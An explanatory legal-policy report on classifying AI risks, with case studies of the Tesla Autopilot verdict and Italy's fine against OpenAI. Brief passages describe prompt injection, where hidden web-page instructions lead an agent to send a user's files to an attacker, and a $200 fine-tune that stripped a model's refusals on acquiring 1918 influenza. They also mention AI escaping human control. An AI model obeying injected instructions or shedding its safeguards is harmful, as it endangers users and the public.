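# How law and policy weigh the risks of AI: accidents, data breaches, authoritarian use and existential threat

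## The four kinds of risk and how lawyers tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work such as recognizing faces, steering cars or writing computer code, usually after learning patterns from large amounts of data. Lawyers and policymakers have begun to sort the harms it can cause, and four kinds come up repeatedly: accidents, data breaches, authoritarian use by states, and existential threat. Legal protection against them is very uneven. People hurt in an accident can sue, and in many countries a company that fails to protect personal data can be fined. The legal response to the danger of human extinction has so far consisted mostly of disclosure duties and proposals.

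This report uses a few legal terms throughout. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A regulator is a public body, such as a data protection authority or a road safety agency, that applies statutes to an industry and can usually investigate and penalize violations. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to compensate the victim. Standing is the right to bring a claim. In US federal courts it requires a concrete injury, so disapproving of a technology is not enough.

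### What decides each label

An accident is unintended harm from an AI system. In early 2018, for example, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

A data breach is a security failure that exposes, alters or loses data. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page, and an AI agent (a program that acts on a user's behalf, say by sending email) might read the page and forward the user's files to the attacker. This is called prompt injection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, describes such attacks as particularly hard to defend against because the instructions arrive in outside material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

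AI can intrude on privacy without a data breach. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) recounts the story of the American retailer Target, whose algorithm predicted from shopping records which customers were pregnant. A father complained that the store was sending his teenage daughter coupons for cribs and baby clothes, then learned that she was pregnant. Target had inferred this from data it already held. None of the data had been stolen or lost, and security rules do little to stop such inferences.

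In authoritarian use, people with state power use AI to watch, censor or repress others. This can happen in any kind of state, including a democracy such as Argentina, where a judge in 2022 declared Buenos Aires's facial recognition system for finding fugitives unconstitutional. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, cites the ruling to show what is at stake when a government tracks people in public, even if its software is accurate.

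An existential threat is a danger of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system that people can no longer switch off and that pursues some goal in ways that harm humanity. Lawyers also use the term "catastrophic risk" for very large harm short of extinction, and statutes tend to set their own thresholds for it in deaths or money.

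Each label depends on a different fact. An accident is defined by intent, a data breach by what is lost, authoritarian use by who is acting, and an existential threat by the scale of the harm. One event can meet several of these tests. Suppose an interior ministry uses an AI agent to keep files on protesters, and a fault causes the agent to publish them. This is an accident because nobody meant to release the files, and a data breach because personal data escaped. It is also authoritarian use, because the files existed only because a government was watching its critics. A protester's lawyer would care a good deal which of these to put before a court because, as Kaminski points out, the rules on standing, damages and the duties of the people who run the system vary with the harm and the setting.

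Existential threat can also overlap with the other labels. A system that escaped its developers' control by mistake would be both an accident and an existential threat. Authoritarian use would be an existential threat if a government used AI to make its rule permanent and worldwide, since that could ruin humanity's prospects without killing anyone.

The overlap also causes confusion in the research literature. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,725 entries from 74 published lists of AI risks and found writers using the same word for quite different problems. Their example is "privacy", which in some lists refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data and in others to freedom from government surveillance. Such a leak is close to a data breach, while government surveillance is authoritarian use. A remedy for leaks, such as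 better security, does not stop a government from using its own data as it intends.

To avoid depending on the lists' vocabulary, Slattery and colleagues coded each entry by who causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and when it arises. They coded 42% of the risks as caused by AI systems and 38% as caused by human decisions. They coded 35% as intentional and another 35% as unintentional, with the rest unclear. They coded 62% as arising after a system's release and 13% before it. These figures measure what writers have chosen to mention. The repository has no estimates of how likely or severe each risk is, so a legislator could not use it to decide what to worry about first.

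### Why an unintended harm can still be someone's fault

Intent is probably the hardest of these tests to apply. In the Uber crash, for example, nobody at the company wanted a death, but it would be odd to call it bad luck, because engineers had deliberately turned off the car's emergency brake. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI*). The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

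In everyday speech, "accident" can imply that nobody is to blame. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed that reading in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Shah observed that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse.

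Courts often deal with that middle ground. Much of tort law concerns negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and a victim can prove negligence without proving that anyone meant harm. So the lack of intent that makes an event an accident does little to determine who must pay for the harm.

### How the main classifications divide the field

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber story to discuss how AI policy analysts classify risks. By 2019 analysts commonly divided them into accidents and misuse. Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, such as by faking a video to cause political disruption. An accident was harm caused by a system behaving in unintended ways. Both categories focus attention on one person who could have acted differently, either a malicious user whom the law might deter or cut off from the technology, or an engineer who might have been more careful.

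They objected that in many situations the danger would be much the same whatever any one person did. They called this a structural perspective, and compared it to asking why a slope had become steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the avalanche off. They drew a parallel with the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking schedules forced states to mobilize fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped bring on the war and widen it. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. An AI equivalent might be software that can track a rival's missile submarines. If the rival feared losing its ability to retaliate, it would have a reason to escalate first, and a nuclear war could follow even if no AI system did any of the fighting.

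This is awkward for lawyers because a lawsuit needs a defendant. Zwetsloot and Dafoe still leave a role for law. Legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on everyone at once by writing rules and specifying who is liable for what. If Uber and its competitors had all faced the same braking requirement, Uber's engineers would have had less reason to switch off their braking system. The problem is harder between countries because no legitimate authority governs them all.

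Arbel and colleagues, three American law professors, sort risks mainly by time. The present harms they list are discrimination, fraud and invasions of privacy. The potential future harms are unemployment and inequality, military uses, totalitarianism and terrorism, and threats to democracy. They deal separately with the alignment problem, the unsolved challenge of making AI systems pursue their goals while respecting human values, and discuss extinction as part of it. They do not think a large-scale AI calamity is likely, and they consider an existential catastrophe even less likely, but they find enough theoretical and suggestive evidence to take both seriously.

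Sorting by date has its own problems, as they partly admit when they call the line between present and future harms blurry. They list facial recognition that lets the authorities monitor a population as a present privacy harm, and dictators using facial recognition to detect dissent as a future one. They barely discuss everyday accidents. They treat a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian as a problem with one application of AI, which other legal scholars had already written about.

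The classification with the most official standing is that of Bengio and colleagues, who took advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. They use three headings. Malicious use covers fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. By loss of control they mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, with extinction as the most extreme outcome that some experts consider plausible. (Others use the phrase more loosely, for any system that acts outside what its developer intended and can readily stop. A loss of control in that sense may be quite minor.)

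Two of the four kinds of risk, data breaches and authoritarian use, have no heading of their own in this scheme. The 2025 edition covered privacy, but the 2026 edition omits it because it covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Data breaches therefore appear mainly under cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and they leave human rights questions to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. Still, a policymaker who took the three headings for a full list of AI's dangers would overlook much of what courts and data protection authorities deal with.

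None of these schemes lines up neatly with the four kinds, and some of the matches below are loose.

| Kind of risk | What decides the label | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Arbel and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody intended the harm | Accident, often with structural causes | No heading of its own; appears under military uses and alignment | Malfunctions (reliability) |
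| Data breach | Data exposed, altered or lost | Misuse if someone breaks in, accident if a system leaks | Closest to privacy, a present harm | Malicious use (cyberattacks) |
| Authoritarian use | The state is acting | Misuse | Privacy now, totalitarianism later | No heading of its own |
| Existential threat | Scale of the harm | No heading of its own; any of the three could lead to it | Alignment problem | Malfunctions (loss of control) |

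The word "systemic" needs care because its meaning varies between texts. When Arbel and colleagues call for systemic regulation, they mean regulating AI as a technology, from research and development onward, as well as regulating particular uses of it. Bengio and colleagues use the word for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. In European Union law, "systemic risk" means a class of large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject.

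Governments also disagree about what counts as a risk. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) identifies 314 specific risks in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China and in 16 company policies. Its main American source, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Unauthorized privacy violations, which include data breaches, are one of the few broader categories that appear in all three jurisdictions. Only Chinese rules have a category for disrupting social order. Companies there must also guard against content "subverting state power" or "undermining national unity", demands the study describes as censorship. So a duty that a Chinese regulator classifies as AI safety may be what lawyers elsewhere would call authoritarian use.

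### Making injurers pay and acting in advance

The law has two main tools for controlling a risk. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it afterward, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make people careful beforehand. Regulation applies before any harm occurs, by requiring testing or a license, or by banning an activity outright. Road traffic law has long used both. Drivers need licenses and must obey speed limits, and a careless driver who hits someone owes damages.

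Early legal writing on AI was mostly about what happens when a machine takes over from a person, and much of it concerned liability. Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, writes that scholars wondered who would be responsible when an automated car crashed or when a doctor relied on an algorithm's recommendation. Regulators then turned to what Kaminski and others call risk regulation, which is usually overseen by an expert agency rather than a court. It aims to encourage benefits and reduce harms across society, and generally does not give injured individuals a remedy. It also assumes that society will use the technology and that the technology's faults can be fixed. The preferred tool in AI law is the impact assessment, in which a company or public body identifies, documents and often reduces a system's risks before releasing it.

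There are decent reasons for the turn. AI harms often affect many people at once, and a claimant may struggle to prove what caused the harm. Some are so far only risks of future injury, and a court may refuse to hear claims based on them. Kaminski compares AI harms with pollution, where injured people face a collective action problem because everyone would gain from a lawsuit but each has a reason to leave it to somebody else.

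But Kaminski also thinks the turn loses a good deal. It usually offers injured people no compensation, which leaves them worse off and weakens the deterrent for other companies. It also usually gives them no hearing, and the chance to contest a decision is valuable in itself because it treats the person as someone who is owed an answer.

An agency that assesses a facial recognition system will more readily reduce its error rate than deal with the harm of pervasive public surveillance, because only the error rate can be measured. Correcting the errors might even make the surveillance worse. Kaminski borrows the term "techno-correctionist" from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin for this habit of improving a technology without first deciding whether anyone should use it. Similarly, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required an independent check for systems that formed part of products already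 under safety rules, but let makers certify most of the systems that mainly threatened fundamental rights themselves, a difference Kaminski found strange.

Regulators also handle unknown dangers badly. Kaminski cites a case in which American regulators assumed that buried solid nuclear waste would stay in place, although they knew they could not be sure. The rock turned out to have fractures that let water through, and plutonium can travel in water. An agency with a strong preference for numbers may treat a probability it cannot estimate as zero, which would be worrying in the regulation of AI.

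The last loss is information. Lawyers who stand to earn money from a class action have a strong incentive to find a company's internal documents. In other industries, they have uncovered facts that regulators had missed, and public anger then pushed the regulators to act. Without lawsuits, an agency depends far more on what companies choose to tell it, and the industry may end up directing the agency that supervises it.

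Kaminski's criticism, written in April 2023, rests mainly on three examples: voluntary frameworks from Singapore and the US standards agency NIST, and the EU's AI law, which was then still a draft. That is a narrow base for a claim about AI law in general, though the paper also points to examples in Canada, New York and elsewhere. Kaminski accepts that risk regulation can be stricter, with bans, revocable licenses, monitoring after release, and even compensation schemes. So most of the losses come from the light version that lawmakers had been choosing, and they could choose a stricter one.

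Arbel and colleagues want something much closer to the heavy version, with official approval of new AI systems before release as well as lawsuits. One of their reasons is that a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. In an experiment they describe, researchers at MIT spent roughly $200 to strip the safeguards from a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The original model had refused a request for help in acquiring live 1918 influenza virus, but the altered one gave step-by-step advice. The experiment shows that a developer's precautions may count for little after release, and a lawsuit at that point comes late. It does not show that $200 is enough to cause a pandemic because, as they note, the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

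Which legal tools are useful depends heavily on the kind of harm. A car crash leaves an injured person and a company to sue, and Kaminski expects that US tort law covers AI failures in safety-critical settings. It offers no clearly available claim for privacy failures. When AI is used for authoritarian ends, the government that would have to write the rules is often the one running the system. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or collect damages, so liability could help only by making developers more careful about the smaller harms that might come first.

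## Accidents: the Tesla Autopilot verdict

In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car that hit them was running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Engineers class Autopilot as Level 2 automation because it steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but still requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

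### The crash

The facts appear in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims and experts the jury would hear. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple.

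The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot displayed a visual alert and shut off about 1.65 seconds before the impact.

McGee admitted at once that he had not been looking. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the system disabled Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

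### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for product liability. Their main claims were for strict liability, so they had to prove that the car was defective and that the defect helped cause the harm, but not that Tesla had been careless. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

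The plaintiffs alleged three main defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, it did too little to check that they were paying attention, and the car failed to brake or warn of obstacles it had detected. The first was probably the easiest to prove. Tesla's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on along a two-lane county road like this one. The plaintiffs' experts said that General Motors already confined its rival system, Super Cruise, to approved roads, a technique called geofencing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, had also recommended such limits after an earlier fatal Tesla crash. It sent its report to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond.

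The other claim that reached the jury was failure to warn. Manufacturers do not have to warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which Tesla had made less obvious. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. McGee testified that he thought of the system as a copilot that would avoid crashes.

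Florida law usually bars a claim about a warning the user never read, but not if the manufacturer's own failings kept the user from reading it. Tesla said McGee had not read the manual. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to learn the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

Bloom dismissed two further claims, for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The misrepresentation claim failed because no evidence showed that the victims themselves had relied on anything Tesla said. A bystander in Florida can therefore sue over the design of the car that hit them, but not over careless advertising that misled its driver.

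### Blaming the driver

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and it had a good deal of evidence. McGee accepted that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision. One of them, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. She also had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

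Tesla (2025) also argued, in a motion filed after the trial, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo by sending them at night toward the side of a parked vehicle. Bloom let the jury hear about most of these tests. However, the cars' driver-assistance systems were off during the tests, and the two sides disagreed about which Autopilot functions were still working when McGee pressed the accelerator.

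Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. It won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had done nothing wrong.

Florida law also posed a problem for the defense, because an injury can have several legal causes, each of which need only be a substantial one. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made McGee's carelessness more likely, because people watch less closely when a machine seems to be driving well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had similarly found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and degree of control encouraged them to trust it. These findings made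 the plaintiffs' theory plausible for drivers in general, but the evidence about what McGee would have done in a different car was much weaker.

### How the jury reached $243 million

The eight jurors deliberated for less than a day, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. They found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. They also set compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the victims' losses, and punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's analysis, puts the full losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its 33% share of those losses, but all of the punitive damages.

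| Part of the award | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla had to pay. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

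To win punitive damages in Florida, the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which in a case about a car's design means a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, reasoning that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because she had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have fixed it.

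### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending there in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

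Much of the money depends on which damages figure is used to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, generally three times compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sets out Tesla's side in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). According to the brief, Bloom used the full $129 million in losses, which gives a cap of $387 million and leaves the punitive award unchanged. The Chamber would use only Tesla's share, $42.57 million, for a cap of $127.71 million. That would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million.

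The Chamber supports its reading with an extreme case in which a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much. It also relies on a 2023 decision in which Florida's highest court used the reduced compensation figure to judge whether an award was proportionate. Florida's attorney general has sided with Tesla, with support from Alabama and Georgia. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap.

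The punitive award also faces a constitutional argument. The Supreme Court has suggested that when compensatory damages are already substantial, punitive damages should perhaps only equal them, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $85 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further and finds no basis for any punitive damages, because the jury mostly blamed the driver. That does not quite follow, since a company can behave recklessly and still contribute less to a crash than a reckless driver does.

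### The negligence formula

How much safety should a manufacturer have to pay for? The best-known legal answer comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost is lower than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. In symbols, the law requires the precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost of the precaution), P the probability of the harm and L the loss.

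Suppose a $50 safeguard would remove a 1 in 200,000 chance that a car causes a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $20 million divided by 200,000, or $100 per car, so a careful manufacturer would spend the $50. The formula would not require the safeguard if it cost $150, or if the risk were only 1 in 500,000 (an expected loss of $40).

The jury in *Benavides* did not need to apply this formula, because the claims before it were for strict liability. But the risk-utility test involves a similar comparison between a risk and the alternative that would have reduced it. The burden includes more than the price of parts. The Chamber argues that cars that braked automatically for objects outside their lane would sometimes brake for things that were not there and might be hit from behind. This is a fair objection to the plaintiffs' third alleged defect but a weak one to geofencing, whose main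 drawback is that drivers lose a convenience on some roads.

Splitting the fault weakens the manufacturer's incentive to add safeguards. If every jury divided it as this one did, a manufacturer that left out the $50 safeguard would expect to pay 33% of $100 in compensation, or $33 per car. It would save money by leaving out a safeguard worth twice its price. Drivers would be responsible for the other $67, but they cannot redesign the car. Punitive damages can make up the difference, which is one argument for them even when the driver deserves most of the blame. That argument does not justify any particular sum, and $200 million is hard to derive from a calculation like this.

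### Why courts find accidents familiar

The formula requires a probability and a loss, and both can be estimated for road accidents. Road accidents also have identifiable victims, and Benavides Leon's family and Angulo plainly had standing. Jurors have long put a price on death and injury, however crudely; the $70 million for Angulo was more than the $54 million the plaintiffs had requested. The same approach does not work for harms too large for anyone to compensate.

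The cause of a crash can usually be traced too. In this case the lawyers had McGee's admissions, the car's logs and its video. Even so, Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed on their own, because the systems depended on each other in ways outsiders could not see. The plaintiffs could still win despite that uncertainty because they only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash.

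Insurance spreads the losses from accidents. Most US states require drivers to carry liability insurance, and insurers set prices using large numbers of past claims. Insurers care about verdicts like this one because large awards add to what they pay out. The trade group for American home, car and business insurers joined the Chamber's brief supporting Tesla.

Rates come from crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was running at the time or in the 30 seconds before. Under a June 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to a hospital. They report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly.

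In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 with fully automated vehicles. Tesla's high count does not show that its cars are the most dangerous, because Tesla had far more cars with Level 2 systems on the road than most of its competitors. Its cars also send crash data back automatically, so the company hears about crashes that others may miss. To calculate a crash rate, a regulator also needs the miles driven, which the order does not require companies to report.

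NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Tesla had recalled the software in December 2023 to add stronger checks on attention, but it did not restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. NHTSA then noted 20 crashes in cars that had received the fix and opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked.

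### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union revised its law for this kind of claim in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law drafted with physical goods in mind, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Lawyers had long argued over whether software on its own was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a car or runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

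Liability is strict, as in Florida. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through software updates, and for failing to supply an update that safety requires. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product defective if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also obtain a presumption of a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. That would help someone in Cummings's position, facing several software systems whose interactions only the manufacturer understands.

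In Europe, by contrast, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured bystander because someone else was also careless, although it can try to recover part of the money from that person. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts generally award much less for grief and pain.

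The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. It covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss or corruption of personal files, but not discrimination or invasions of privacy on their own. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made some of the remaining claims easier to prove. Suppose a company carelessly uses a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants. The applicants would still have had to prove the company's fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the program's output.

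The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Industry groups had argued that the new product rules and the EU's advance safety duties for AI made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, wanted to keep it. Each of the 27 EU countries still applies its own law to claims based on fault, so a victim's chances may depend on where the harm happened.

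### Could large verdicts cost lives?

Tesla's main policy argument is that verdicts like this one will delay technology that saves lives. The Chamber calls this effect an "innovation tax". It points out that the plaintiffs said only cars with a system like Autopilot needed geofencing or camera monitoring, so Tesla might have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance. The Chamber also worries about hindsight. Safety features spread quickly, so a jury in 2025 may find a 2019 car primitive, even though Florida law requires jurors to judge the design by what was known in 2019.

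The worry is reasonable for cars that are safer than human drivers. A company whose cars cause two deaths where people would have caused ten can expect lawsuits over the two, but it isn't paid for saving the other eight lives. There is now decent evidence that some automated cars are safer than human drivers. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared the 56.7 million miles its taxis drove up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury, although the second figure has a wide margin of error. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its taxis avoid some of the conditions that people drive in.

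But Waymo's cars do not depend on a distracted person to take over, as Level 2 systems can. The safety evidence for Level 2 systems is much weaker. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, studied systems from Nissan and BMW and found little sign that partial automation prevented crashes. Tesla has published figures showing far fewer crashes with Autopilot on than off. The plaintiffs called them misleading, and the comparison is flawed because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

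Even a product that is safer on average can have a flaw that is cheap to fix. Even if Autopilot had halved crashes overall, it would still have made sense to keep drivers from using it on roads that its manual ruled out. It is also reasonable to require geofencing only in cars with such a system, since a car without one gives its driver no reason to look away. The Chamber has a stronger argument about unpredictability. Manufacturers can plan for a rule requiring them to restrict a feature to suitable roads, but it is much harder to plan for a punitive award that could be $200 million, $128 million or nothing, depending on how an appeals court interprets a damages cap more than six years after the crash.

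## Data breaches: Italy's case against OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, saw the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, temporarily banned the company from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It later fined OpenAI €15 million. The breach had prompted the case but accounted for only €320,000 of the fine. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

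### What went wrong at ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the cause was a bug in open-source software that its servers used to fetch stored information about users. The servers reused a shared pool of connections for all requests. If someone canceled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user's request could pick it up. This usually produced an error message, but if the leftover data happened to be of the type the second request expected, ChatGPT displayed it as normal. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge of canceled requests.

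Over the next nine hours, the fault may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. These details were names, email and payment addresses, and each card's type, expiry date and last four digits, but not full card numbers. The Garante counted 440 people in Italy among those potentially affected. OpenAI believed very few users' details had reached anyone else. This was an accident as well as a data breach, because nobody had attacked the company.

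### The ban and the fine

The Garante opened its inquiry after reading press reports of the fault. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and soon raised other objections. OpenAI had not told people that it was training its models on their data or shown a legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people. The service was for users over 13, but OpenAI did not check users' ages.

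On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) cites the company's offer to cooperate and take concrete measures. The conditions included a clearer privacy notice, ways for people to object to the use of their data in training, age checks, and an information campaign in the Italian media. None dealt with the security of users' accounts. OpenAI had fixed the bug on the day it found it. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of April.

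The Garante decided on the fine on November 2, 2024, and made it public that December. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divides it into three parts:

| Violation | Fine | Garante's view of its gravity |
|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training, poor information for the public, no age checks | €9 million | High |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the breach | €320,000 | Low |
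| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | €5.68 million | High |

The dispute over OpenAI's legal basis was partly about documentation. The GDPR lists six grounds on which a company may process personal data, such as consent, and a company has to choose one before it starts. OpenAI relied on "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its own purposes against people's rights. Its first draft of that assessment dated from February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT's launch. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training at all, which it considered a matter for the Irish authority.

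The transparency failings were more substantial. The privacy policy was only in English, and it contained no information for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose personal information OpenAI had collected from the web. People who did not know about this collection could hardly object to it. For the campaign, OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview and bought advertisements without first agreeing on the content with the Garante.

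The breach penalty was small in total but came to about €727 for each of the 440 Italians potentially exposed. The €9 million penalty came to €5 for each of the 1.8 million Italians who used ChatGPT every month, and much less if one counts everyone whose data was on the web. The Garante did not set the fines per person, but the comparison suggests how expensive a minor breach can be relative to a practice that affects a whole country. AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the total fine "disproportionate".

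### Why the court annulled it

OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on the condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision because the wrong authority had made it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an office in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that office is. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so each country's authority could act on its own territory. The Irish authority recognized OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had formally charged the company. The Garante continued its case and issued its decision that November.

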